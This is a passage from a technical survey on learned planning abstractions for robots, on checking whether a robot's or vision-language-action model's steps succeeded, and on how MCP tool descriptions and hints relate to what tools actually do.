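For each ordered pair of skills oᵢ and oⱼ, a table stores the probability that oⱼ can start right after oᵢ, so ten skills need 100 entries. Multiplying the entries for each consecutive pair of steps in a plan gives the probability that the whole plan can run, provided the first step can start.

Picking up A doesn't determine the position of everything else in the room. Under a weaker version of the assumption, a skill sets some variables to values that don't depend on the start and leaves the others unchanged. The variables it sets are its *mask*. An auditor should ask for the mask because it lists the measured variables that the skill changes, including ones that no predicate covers. The mask can still miss small changes, such as a slight nudge of B, because Andersen and Konidaris use a simple threshold to separate real changes from noise.

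The assumption fails for a skill such as "walk through the door you are facing", because the robot may end up in very different rooms. The remedy is to *partition* the skill, which means dividing its starting states into classes and treating each class as a separate option. James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022), in *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning*, write the requirement for each class c as

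P(x′ | x, o, c) ≈ P(x′ | o, c).

Once the planner knows the class, the exact starting state should make almost no difference.

Suppose block A stands against a wall half the time, and the skill always grasps it from above when it is by the wall and by its sides when it is in the open. Without a partition of the starting states, the table gives a 50% chance that put-on-shelf(A) can follow. It also wrongly implies that setting A down and trying again would raise the chance to 75%, when every try next to the wall ends in the same grasp. With a partition, the chance is 0% by the wall and 100% in the open. If the network instead picks the grasp at random from the same starting state, no partition will help, and the description has to list both outcomes with their probabilities.

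### A description learned from 4,000 runs

Konidaris and colleagues tried the probabilistic method on the Treasure Game, a computer game in which an agent climbs ladders, flips handles, and fetches a key and a treasure. The agent had nine skills and ran 40 sequences of 100 skills chosen at random. From these 4,000 executions, the program divided the nine skills into 39 partitioned skills and wrote a probabilistic PDDL file with 345 operators. The shortest plan for bringing the treasure home has 42 steps, which take about 3,800 low-level actions. An ordinary planner solved the problem in less than a fifth of a second.

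The file is less suitable for reviewing plans because when the program estimated a chance above 95% that the agent could execute an operator, it rounded the estimate up to 100%. If all 42 steps were at 96%, the plan would run to the end only 18% of the time, but the file would list every step as certain to start. Rounding is reasonable for a planner in a game, but a file that people use to approve plans should keep the original estimates.

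The symbols also have names such as symbol29, which don't describe what they mean. Konidaris and colleagues explain one operator by showing 50 samples from the distribution behind each of its symbols. The pictures show that symbol28 and symbol29 together mean the agent is standing on a block in the middle of the screen. A reviewer could work through one operator this way, but could hardly do the same for all 345.

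Konidaris and colleagues also used the method outside games, on a mobile robot that learned from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. One of the symbols it learned means that a cupboard door is open, and the robot must check this before it tries to pick up the bottle inside.

Thousands of random runs are difficult to carry out on a physical robot. Andersen and Konidaris instead keep a probability distribution over possible descriptions and choose the skills whose results should reduce its uncertainty the most. In their two test games, this needed considerably less data than random exploration. A reviewer could also use the distribution to distinguish a precondition based on three runs from one based on three hundred.

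### Operators and samplers from demonstrations

Learning can also go in the other direction, from symbols to skills. In the method of Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, the predicates are given, and a program learns both the skills and their descriptions from demonstrations:

1. It cuts each demonstration wherever a fact about contact changes, for example when the fingers touch A.
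2. It groups the pieces that change the same facts, apart from the names of the objects.
3. For each group, it writes an operator. The effects are the changes that the pieces share, and the precondition contains the facts that were true at the start of every piece.
4. It trains a policy that steers toward a particular detailed state, called the subgoal, and a *sampler* that proposes subgoals.

Wherever a skill's precondition holds, its sampler should propose a subgoal in which the skill's listed effects hold, and its policy should reach that subgoal. Training doesn't guarantee this, so the planner tries each step in a simulator and samples another subgoal if the effects don't appear.

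The sampler lets the planner take later steps into account. In one test environment, a robot presses buttons with its gripper or with a stick. It should hold the stick lower when the buttons are far away, although the fact Grasped(robot, stick) is the same for every grip. For the shelf, a sampler could propose grasps from above and from the side, and the planner would keep one from the side. This would return the choice of grasp to the planner, even though the skill is a neural network.

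Learned preconditions can be too strict. If there is a predicate for dryness and block A was dry in every demonstration, dry(A) becomes a precondition even if the skill also works on wet blocks. Preconditions can also be too loose, which is more serious. The method discards facts about objects that the step doesn't affect, so the precondition of pick-up(A) can't include whether a soda can is in front of A. The planner has to find out that the can is in the way by simulating the step. Silver and colleagues trained on 100 to 250 demonstrations in four environments whose dynamics the planner knew exactly. A real robot's simulator would be less accurate, so the learned preconditions and effects would be less reliable.

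### Operators that leave out effects

The operators in that method have to predict every fact that changes. Kumar, McClinton and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict* that this hurts planning when actions change many facts at once. In Sorting Books, a simulated household task, a robot that moves toward a book also comes within reach of whatever else is nearby. In one demonstration, it ended up within reach of two books, two board games and a video game. An operator that predicts all of these changes fits only that particular arrangement of objects.

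Kumar and colleagues therefore keep only the changes that a plan needs, which they find by working backward from the goal g:

Nₙ = g,  Nᵢ = Preᵢ₊₁ ∪ (Nᵢ₊₁ − Addᵢ₊₁).

Nᵢ is the set of facts that must hold after step i. For the shelf, the goal is on-shelf(A). Before the placement, holding(A) must be true, and before the pick-up, handempty, clear(A) and ontable(A) must be true. None of these facts involves B, so the operator for pick-up(A) doesn't have to predict what happens to B.

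This loosens the link between the two levels. Earlier, a motion carried out a step only if the facts after the motion were exactly the predicted ones. Now the predicted facts only have to be among them:

F(α(x), step) ⊆ α(f(x, a)).

Kumar and colleagues compared their method with one that learns a separate operator for every distinct set of changes. The table shows the share of new tasks each method solved within the time limit.

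| Simulated task | Operators with necessary changes only | Operators with all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Cluttered Painting | 99.2% | 0% |
| Locking Windows | 100% | 90% |
| Collecting Cans | 77% | 0% |
| Sorting Books | 69% | 0% |

Leaving out effects did not improve results in the plain painting task, where actions change few facts, but it improved them greatly when there was clutter. The last three tasks had only ten training demonstrations each, and the standard errors for the last two are about 12 percentage points, but the gaps are far larger.

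#### What the auditor loses

A learned operator must delete any fact that stopped being true during a demonstration, because otherwise it would predict something false, but it can leave out facts that became true. The learned operator for moving to a book even deletes every other "reachable" fact, although several items are still within reach. An auditor who applies the usual PDDL convention would conclude that the robot can reach nothing else. Under the looser rule, the deletion only means that the plan can't count on reaching anything else.

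The choice of predicates therefore matters. If the robot tips over a cup in a demonstration, the operator may omit spilled(cup) but has to delete upright(cup). An auditor worried about spills should ask for an upright predicate, and could also add upright(cup) to the goal, which makes it a necessary fact throughout the plan. The learned deletion may be so broad that no object is certain to be upright, but that errs on the side of caution.

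Keeping two descriptions of each skill would probably be better still. The demonstrations already record every change in the facts, so software could store a full list of these changes and their frequencies next to each short operator. The planner would use the operator, and the auditor would read the list.

Neither description can contain an effect that never occurred in the data. Suppose a program learns send-payment from the records of an account that always held thousands of dollars. No payment in those records left the account unable to cover 200 dollars, so the learned operator omits that effect, as the hand-written one did.

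#### Keeping the rare outcomes

Some methods also omit effects by keeping only the most frequent outcome of each action. If pick-up(A) ends with a grasp from above in seven runs out of ten, the resulting file lists that grasp as the only outcome. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) keep every observed outcome with its frequency. Their system samples many ordinary PDDL files according to these frequencies, plans with each, and considers the most common plan first. Before the robot acts, a second neural network predicts where the objects will end up, and the system rejects the plan if the prediction is too far from the goal.

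In this system the goal specifies a position for every object, so a plan that sweeps B away would fail the check if the network predicted that movement. But the network represents an object only by its position and type, so a cup that tips over in place would look almost unchanged. The two networks also learn from the same interactions, so both will probably miss any accident that isn't in the data.

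### Planning over black-box skills

Sometimes nobody can retrain or inspect a skill, for example when it comes with the robot. *Task and Skill Planning* (Hedegaard, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner, TASP, that needs only a *kinematic envelope* for such a skill. The envelope gives the robot and object positions from which the skill can start and those in which it normally ends. It ignores everything else, such as whether a whiteboard is dirty. TASP plans one motion to bring the robot into the starting region and another to move it away after the skill has run.

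Hedegaard and colleagues gave a Spot robot seven skills, only three of which relied mainly on motion planning. Among the others, it closed doors with a skill learned from demonstrations, erased a whiteboard with force control and opened doors with the manufacturer's built-in function. The task was to erase a whiteboard in the next room. The robot had to open the door to get in, then close it because the open door blocked the board. TASP found a 14-action plan. The robot fetched the eraser, carried it through the door, put it on a filing cabinet, closed the door, picked the eraser up again and wiped the board. In a second demonstration, a two-armed robot spread peanut butter on bread in five steps.

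These two demonstrations come without success rates, so they show that such planning is possible but not how often it works. Engineers also supplied the predicates and envelopes by hand. For the door, TASP had one static model from before the skill and one from after it, but none of the swing in between. A reviewer could check where the robot would stand, but not whether the door would hit someone as it swung.

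### Learned shortcuts

*SLAP* (Liu, Li and Eysenbach, 2025) adds skills that no engineer planned. It starts with a planner that can pick and place objects, looks for pairs of symbolic states that no existing skill connects directly, and uses reinforcement learning to train a shortcut from the first state to the second. The reward is −1 per time step until the robot reaches the second state. In one task, a tower of blocks stands where the robot has to put a target block. The original planner removes the tower block by block. With SLAP, the robot picks up the target block and slaps the tower aside.

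| Simulated task | Time steps without shortcuts | Time steps with SLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 2D | 25.9 | 17.6 | 32% |
| Obstacle Tower | 245.8 | 79.2 | 68% |
| Cluttered Drawer | 352.1 | 165.8 | 53% |
| Cleanup Table | 431.8 | 115.2 | 73% |

Both versions solved every test task, while reinforcement learning alone solved none. Two other learning methods could use the predefined skills but had no planner to order them. They solved Obstacle 2D every time but never solved the other three tasks, so the planner was useful on the longer tasks.

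The reward counts only time, so training doesn't penalize the robot for how hard it hits the tower or where the blocks land, as long as the right symbolic facts hold at the end. The shortcut's policy also receives information only about "relevant" objects, those that appear in the facts it is supposed to change. Liu and colleagues note that only some of the tower's blocks count as relevant to the slap, even though it moves the whole tower. They acknowledge that execution can be less predictable than in ordinary task and motion planning, and suggest adding safety constraints to the training. Without such constraints, a reviewer should treat each shortcut as a new skill that needs its own tests, even if its symbolic effects look harmless.

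### Repairing a description

When a description turns out to be wrong, software or an engineer can correct it from observed executions, which is called *abstraction repair*. The software records the symbolic facts before and after each run and compares them with the prediction. The type of mismatch suggests the repair:

| Observation | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| The precondition held, but the skill couldn't start | Add a missing condition |
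| A listed effect sometimes didn't occur | Add a second outcome with its frequency |
| A fact changed that the effects don't mention | Add the effect |
| Identical symbolic states led to different results | Partition the skill or add a predicate |

Suppose put-on-shelf(A) fails in 70 of 100 runs, and holding(A) was true before each of them. The quick repair records a success rate of 30%, which is accurate but doesn't help the planner do better. If the software also examines the detailed states, it finds that all 30 successes began with a side grasp and all 70 failures with a grasp from above. It can then add held-by-sides(A) as a precondition, and the planner can look for a way to make it true.

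The payment needs to be partitioned by starting balance, with the dividing line at 400 dollars. Paying 200 dollars from a balance of 500 leaves enough for another such payment, while paying it from a balance of 300 does not. Adding "the account can no longer cover 200 dollars" as an effect of every payment would be wrong for accounts that start with at least 400 dollars, and leaving it out everywhere would bring back the original mistake.

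A vision-language model can also propose repairs, but the evidence for them still has to come from the runs. If the system accepts any repair that lets the planner find a plan, the easiest repair is often to delete a precondition that blocks the plan, even if that precondition was correct. The system should therefore test each repair on runs that it didn't use to produce the repair, including failed ones.

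### Whether an old approval still holds

A repair changes the description but not the robot's behavior. The plan is therefore no more dangerous than before, but the reviewer may have approved it on false information. Software can run the old plan through the new description and compare the predicted facts and probabilities with the original predictions. If the repair only adds a precondition that the plan already satisfies, the approval can stand. If it adds the fact that the cup spills, the plan should go back to the reviewer. Some plans will be invalid under the new description, such as the one that makes ten payments of 200 dollars from a balance of 200.

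Retraining is harder to notice, because the skill changes and its description stays the same. Suppose the developers retrain pick-up(A), and its success rate rises from 95% to 98%, but the new version grasps A from above 90% of the time instead of 70%. The chance that the same plan gets A onto the shelf falls from about 27% to 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.95, or about 9%.

The theory supports treating a skill's old description as out of date once the skill is retrained. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015), the skills determine the representation, and adding new high-level skills must result in a new one. A retrained skill can have a different initiation set and different outcomes, and the old symbols described the old ones. Such changes are especially hard to see at higher levels. In Konidaris's example, a robot combines its skills for grasping and moving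 an apple until only one action remains, swap-apple, along with two facts about which box holds the apple. If the grasping skill were retrained, the description of swap-apple could stay exactly the same.

Adding a skill, such as one of SLAP's shortcuts, doesn't affect an approved plan that uses only the old skills. But if the reviewer approved a goal and left the planning to the software, it may now choose the new shortcut.

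Less has to be relearned when an unchanged skill moves to a new place. James and colleagues separate what an agent learns about its skills in general from what depends on the location. In a Minecraft example, the agent can break a gold block if it stands in front of an intact one at a particular spot. In a new level, it only has to relearn the symbol for the spot. An approval could carry over in the same way, with new checks only for the part that depends on the room.

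An approval should record the version of the description and of every skill in the plan. After retraining, testers should run the new skill from the same starting states as the old one and compare how the runs end, including which grasp the robot used and what else moved. A comparison of success rates alone would have missed the change in pick-up(A). Rare effects take many runs to detect. If 300 runs show no spill, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

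## Checking during execution whether a robot's step has worked

A skill that succeeds in 98 of 100 tests still fails sometimes, and the tests don't show which run will fail. Software can detect a failure only by observing the world while the robot works. An *effect check* tests, after a step, whether the step's stated effect holds in the world. It is meant to catch refinements that fail when run and false reports of success, which are two of the gaps between a step and its execution.

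### The monitoring loop

For pick-up(A), a typical loop has five stages:

1. The software checks from current sensor data that the precondition holds. If it doesn't, the software asks for a new plan.
2. It starts the skill.
3. It watches progress while the skill runs, at the very least with a time limit.
4. When the skill ends, it observes the scene again and tests whether the hand holds A.
5. If the test passes, it continues with the next step. If not, it retries the skill or replans from the current scene.

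Plan executives have used timeouts and retries for decades, but neural networks now judge from camera images many of the conditions that executives check. In *Atomic Policy* (2026), a vision-language model (VLM), which can answer questions about images, lists the symbolic facts that hold in the scene. A planner then finds the shortest sequence of steps to the goal. If a step runs out of time, the system replans from the latest image, so the robot doesn't repeat work it has already finished.

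The skill can also supply the check. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) trains a network that outputs both the motion and a probability for each symbolic fact, and counts a fact as true when its probability is above 0.5. However, a network that misjudges where A is may get both the grasp and the check wrong.

Other systems do not check whether a step had its intended effects. *EvoPlan* (2026) tests a mobile robot's route against safety rules before the robot drives, then simply records the effects listed in the PDDL file. After pick-up(A), such a system would record holding(A) even if the gripper had closed without grasping A.

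### What a VLA receives from a plan step

The skill behind a plan step is increasingly a vision-language-action model. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) writes its behavior as

aₜ = π(oₜ, l),

where oₜ contains the current camera images and often the robot's joint positions, l is the instruction, and aₜ is the next motor command. The instruction stays the same throughout the run. For pick-up(A) it might be "pick up the red block". The VLA doesn't receive the precondition, the list of effects or the next step in the plan, so nothing in its input indicates that A has to go on a low shelf afterward.

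Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) generate actions from random noise, so the same image and instruction can produce a good grasp on one try and a miss on the next. They usually produce a *chunk* of several actions at a time, and the robot executes part of it before the VLA receives a new image.

In some tests the phrase hardly matters. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version with instructions. The test scenes looked so much like the training scenes that the image was usually enough to identify the task. This result comes from one model and one benchmark, and language has more influence where a scene allows several tasks. But that influence may not be the intended one. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), changed instructions often led a VLA to repeat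 another behavior from its training demonstrations instead of performing the one requested.

A missing object may not stop a VLA either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that two current models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, react strongly to words for directions but comparatively little to the name of an object that isn't there. A robot told to "pick up the red block" could therefore pick up a blue one if somebody has taken the red one away.

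Adding "by its sides" to the phrase may not produce the grasp needed for the shelf. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports experiments that reran failed episodes with a plain retry, a verbal correction, and a correction that meant the opposite. The models' actions did not reflect the corrections. Software that needs a side grasp should therefore check for one after the pick-up.

### PLanAR's symbolic checks

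*PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) bases planning, checking and recovery on PDDL. Engineers write the actions, and a VLM turns an instruction and a camera image into a planning problem, which an ordinary planner solves. Before each action, the VLM judges every precondition from an image and describes the visual evidence for its answer. It also reviews the proposed grasp, and if it rejects the grasp, the robot takes a closer image with its wrist camera. After the action, the VLM judges each listed effect. If an effect check fails, the robot returns to the same action with a new image, but if a precondition fails, the system makes a new plan.

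To test the checks, a person took the second of three fruits out of the gripper and put it back on the table. Two versions ran without checks, one with actions written directly by the VLM and the other with a PDDL plan. Both carried on as if the robot still held the fruit. With checks, the robot detected the loss and tried to pick up the fruit again. It missed, detected the miss, and went on to sort all three. TiPToP, which uses only its first image, sorted two. Without a check that compared the listed effects with the scene, the PDDL notation made no difference to recovery.

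The timing of the checks also matters. In a stacking task where a person moved a block during the first grasp, the robot never succeeded without checks. When it checked only once, at the end, it kept stacking on top of the mistake and then had to take the blocks apart.

The loop is only as good as its judge. Guo and colleagues tested several VLMs on 61 precondition and effect checks and ran each as the only VLM in 20 sorting trials:

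| VLM | Correct checks | Time per check | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 5.3 s | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.4% | 13.3 s | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics | 95.1% | 10.1 s | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.6% | 11.4 s | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, with a separate object detector | 58.2% | 8.6 s | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro failed mainly because it located objects badly, and it reached 70% with a separate detector. The lowest-scoring models failed mostly on the checks. A common mistake was to report an empty gripper after a successful pick. After such a false alarm, the robot may try to pick up a block it is already holding.

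Sorting three objects takes six checks. If each check is 90% accurate, the probability that all six are correct is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Guo and colleagues treat this as the chance of finishing the trial, which is slightly pessimistic because some wrong answers only lead to a retry. These models are no longer the newest, but errors would still compound across checks with a more accurate model. The checks are also slow, and a trial with Gemini 3 Flash took 334 seconds on average.

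### How far to trust a report of success

Suppose a skill succeeds 90% of the time. Its detector accepts 95% of the successes and, by mistake, 10% of the failures. The numbers are only illustrative. A step is reported done with probability

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865.

The step really worked in 0.855 of these 0.865 cases, so a report of "done" is true about 98.8% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that twenty such reports are all true is 0.988²⁰, or about 79%.

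The result depends heavily on the detector:

| Successes accepted | Failures accepted | A single report is true | Twenty reports are all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no real check) | 90% | 12% |
| 60% | 40% | 93.1% | 24% |
| 77% | 23% | 96.8% | 52% |
| 95% | 10% | 98.8% | 79% |

The skill's own success rate also matters. If the skill works only half the time, 90.5% of the steps accepted by the detector in the last row have actually worked, and twenty reports of success are all true only 14% of the time. Deciding how much to trust a detector's reports therefore requires knowing the skill's success rate as well as the detector's accuracy.

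Retries don't improve these figures. With up to three tries, the first detector accepts one of the attempts 99.8% of the time, but still only 98.8% of the attempts it accepts have worked. Its reports of failure are much less reliable. It rejects 13.5% of attempts, and a third of those had worked.

A second detector helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. When both have to accept a step, only 1% of failures get through, and twenty reports of success are all true about 98% of the time, but the pair also rejects almost 10% of successes. A camera and a sensor in the fingers are more likely to make independent mistakes than two VLMs looking at the same image.

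### NS-VLA and its certified steps

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines two such sources. A fixed grammar splits an instruction such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer and close it" into the steps pick, place and close. A pointer marks the current step, and the VLA receives the original instruction plus the words for that step. The pointer moves forward only if a learned classifier labels the step complete and a rule about the gripper is satisfied. The robot must also have made at least two decisions during the step, each covering up to eight motor commands.

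The rule, which uses no images, counts the robot as holding something if the last gripper command was "close" and the fingers are still more than a small threshold apart.

| Step | What the rule requires | What else would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | The robot counts as holding something | It holds the wrong block, or the fingers haven't finished closing |
| Place | The robot held something during the step and then opened the gripper | The block fell on the floor |
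| Open, close or push | Nothing | Anything, since only the classifier decides |

Zhu and colleagues prove that, whatever the classifier's weights, the pointer visits the steps in order without skipping any, stays on each for at least the minimum time, and leaves a step only when the rule allows it. They call this proposition "certified execution". The proof is simple because these properties follow from how the software updates the pointer, and it needs no assumption about how well the VLA performs.

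For the same reason, the proposition doesn't establish that the robot picked up the bowl. That conclusion assumes that the gripper readings are correct, that fingers held apart mean a firm grasp of the right object, and that opening them means the object is in the right place. The proposition also covers only steps that the pointer moves past, and the pointer never moves past the last step. In the drawer example, the rule therefore never tests whether the drawer is closed.

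Zhu and colleagues measured how well the pointer matched events in a simulator. In 68.2% of 940 certified advances, the simulator registered the step's milestone no later than three chunks after the pointer moved, compared with 23.2% without the rule. The other 31.8% came more than three chunks too early or for a step that never happened. For pick steps, that share was 37%. The pointer can't move back, so the robot doesn't return to a step that it left too soon.

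The rule had little effect on task success, which was 40.6% with it and 39.0% without it. It mainly makes the log more accurate. On a real arm, the complete system succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for its underlying VLA. Its largest lead in simulation, 42.0% against 29.3% on long tasks, is less convincing because the 29.3% is an average of three training runs of the VLA, one of which collapsed to 0% while the other two reached 42.5% and 45.5%.

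### Wrong plans and failed skills

A task can fail because the plan could never have reached the goal or because a skill failed during execution. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) separates these two causes. Before the arm moves, a VLM proposes three plans, a *world model* predicts how the scene would look after each step, and a learned critic scores whether the predicted outcome meets the goal.

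The robot attempted six tasks with colored blocks, ten times each. The VLM alone proposed a correct plan in 93.3% of episodes, but the robot completed only 32 of 60. With the world model and critic, every executed plan was correct and the robot completed 50 of 60. All ten failures were grasps or placements that slipped.

Correcting wrong plans explains only a small part of the rise in success rate from 53% to 83%. The VLM alone executed a wrong plan in about 4 episodes, so correcting those plans could account for at most about 4 of the 18 additional successes. The rest must come from skills failing less often, even though both versions used the same skills. That could be luck, or the chosen plans may have been easier to carry out.

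The comparison also gives a reason for caution about the word "verified". When an older world model replaced the paper's own, the critic failed to approve 38% of the plans within the permitted number of attempts, and the robot executed them anyway. These unapproved plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved ones, so that critic's approval did not indicate that a plan was more likely to succeed. Software that runs a plan after its check has failed should at least record the failure.

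### Small verifiers and large judges

Checking can also happen within a step, while the robot can still change course. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language-action model (VLA) propose two action chunks each time and trained HDH, a network with under a million parameters, to pick the better one. HDH learned from 100 of the VLA's own runs per task, labeled only by whether the whole run succeeded.

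On four simulated tasks, HDH raised the success rate from 78.8% to 82.3%, while choosing at random gave 77.5%. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra did no better at the same job, although Hsieh and colleagues tested GPT-5 on far fewer episodes and gave both models a less complete history. HDH was also much faster, with a median time per decision of 0.72 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 27.7 seconds for GPT-5. The VLA alone took 0.68 seconds. On a real arm, HDH raised successes from 67 to 101 out of 150.

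That arm executes 15 commands per second, so it would execute 111 more if it kept moving during the 7.4 seconds a judge took to answer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a VLM monitor that runs while the robot keeps moving. Such a monitor can detect that a task is going badly, but it is too slow to stop the arm from hitting a cup.

Small verifiers are harder to use for new steps than large VLMs. HDH needs a separate network for each task and doesn't read the instruction, so a planner can't use it for a new step until engineers have collected more runs. A large VLM can judge the step without them.

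Both general and specialized judges have trouble with unfamiliar robots. *FailBench* (2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, and the best averaged 77% *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Five models trained to spot robot failures could be compared directly with the general models they came from, and all five did worse. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy for a specialized judge on new recordings of a familiar robot model. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, that judge ranked successes above failures slightly less reliably than the general model did.

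The type of task matters even more. The models in FailBench did well when they could infer a failure by seeing which object had moved. When success depended on physical contact, they performed close to chance, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. If their mistakes split evenly between successes and failures, 0.77 and 0.60 correspond to the two middle rows of the detector table. A camera may therefore be adequate to check that A has left the table, but checking that the grip is firm calls for a sensor in the hand.

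#### Catching a failure before the step ends

Song, Qian and colleagues (2027), in *VLA-Corrector*, trained a small network to monitor a VLA continuously. The network estimates which stage the robot has reached, such as approach or grasp, and how likely a failure is in the next ten time steps. After four alarms in a row, the software drops the rest of the current chunk of actions and adds a recovery phrase to the instruction. This raised the success rate on a simulated benchmark from 70.9% to 80.2%. The phrase may not explain the improvement, because VLAs follow verbal corrections poorly. During recovery the VLA also gets a new image after every three actions instead of every five, which could help by itself.

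Looking more often generally helps a lot. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, ran one VLA with chunks of 50 actions. It succeeded 56.8% of the time when the robot executed whole chunks and 87.2% when the robot looked again after every five actions. Their verifier predicts how much of each chunk the robot can execute and still finish the task. With the verifier, the success rate was 94.7%, with about a third as many calls to the VLA as the five-action version, though an earlier adaptive method did almost as well. They also point out that a VLA can propose the same motion consistently, and software can predict its result accurately, while the gripper still misses the object, so neither consistency nor a good prediction is evidence of success.

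### What an effect check misses

Even a detector for holding(A) that never makes a mistake would not reveal that the robot had scraped A along the wall, hit B on the way and put B back roughly where it was. *InSight* (2026) uses a VLM to compare one image from before the action with one from after it, and neither image would show the collision. Detecting it requires video or a record of the forces on the arm during the motion.

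Other damage is visible afterward, but no check covers it. PLanAR's checker receives only the effects listed for an action, and those of pick-up(A) can all be true while B is lying on the floor.

Software could instead compare all the symbolic facts before and after each step, as in abstraction repair. This would catch B's fall, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 facts has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of steps will produce at least one. The comparison would still miss a spilled cup unless the vocabulary included a term for spills.

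Finally, a camera can't confirm anything about objects out of view, such as whether a cup behind A is upright, and the gripper often hides the block it is holding. *MobiAgent* (2026) sensibly instructs its VLM critic to assume nothing about unseen parts of the scene and to answer "incomplete" when the evidence is ambiguous. This avoids some false reports of success, though it also causes unnecessary retries. But the critic judges only the current step's condition, so an unseen cup doesn't count as ambiguous evidence unless the step is about the cup.

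## Tool descriptions and what the code behind them does

An agent that pays suppliers does so by calling a tool, which is a program that somebody could in principle read line by line. The agent normally can't read the program, so it chooses the tool based on a short description written by the tool's developer, which may not match what the program does.

### What an agent sees of a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release post for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP *server* is a program that offers tools. An MCP *client* is the part of the agent's application that shows the tools to the model and passes the model's calls to the server.

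The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lists the fields of a tool definition. The main ones are a name, a description in ordinary language and an *input schema*, which gives the arguments and their types. An *output schema* for the form of the reply is optional, and so are *annotations*, which are hints about the tool's behavior. A payment tool might look like this:

```
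{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Pay a supplier from the company account",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier": { "type": "string" },
      "amount":   { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["supplier", "amount"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "openWorldHint": true }
}
```

To use a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments. The server runs its own code and returns a result or an error.

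The definition has less in common with the PDDL action for the same payment than it seems to:

| | PDDL action | MCP tool definition |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Typed parameters | Input schema |
| When the step may run | Precondition | No field, perhaps a sentence in the description |
| What the step changes | Effect | No field, perhaps a sentence in the description, plus the hints |
| What comes back | Nothing | Output schema, if the developer wrote one |

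A schema describes how to call a tool, but not when the tool is appropriate or what it changes. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, call this missing information a contract.

A more elaborate schema doesn't close the gap, because its rules check only the message. Since July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, developers can use every JSON Schema keyword, so they can, for example, require a bank code whenever the supplier is abroad. But a call that pays 200 dollars to a supplier the company already paid yesterday still satisfies all these rules.

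Omissions also mean different things in PDDL and MCP. By convention, a fact that a PDDL action's effects don't mention stays the same. MCP has no such convention for tool descriptions, so "Pay a supplier from the company account" leaves open whether the tool also emails the supplier or stores the bank details. A model will probably plan as if the tool does neither.

A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same. A server should notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but rewriting the program behind send_payment doesn't change the list. As with a retrained robot skill, a plan that a reviewer has already approved may then act differently even though its steps read the same.

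### The four behavioral hints

The annotations are the nearest thing MCP has to a formal effect. Four of them are true-or-false hints about behavior, which the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explain in a blog post:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
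| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | The client can safely repeat the call with the same arguments | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | true | Treat the output as possibly hostile |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that a tool without hints modifies things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. This reverses the PDDL convention and is the better choice when strangers write the definitions. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

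Four yes-or-no hints can't describe much of what a tool does. For send_payment, a readOnlyHint of false indicates that the tool changes something, but not that it changes a bank balance. The right value for destructiveHint is also unclear, because a payment adds a line to the ledger but takes money out of the account.

Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked when reviewing the original proposal what use a hint is if it can't be trusted. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers settled on a compromise: every annotation is only a hint, clients must treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give it. A server can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files, and the protocol will not prevent the deletion.

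The MCP maintainers now ask whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. An annotation that is valuable only when it is true is a contract, and the maintainers want the authorization system, the transport or the runtime to enforce it. By that test, readOnlyHint is an awkward case, because its main use is to let a client skip a confirmation, which is safe only if the hint is true. A client that believes a false warning about destructive changes loses only a little time.

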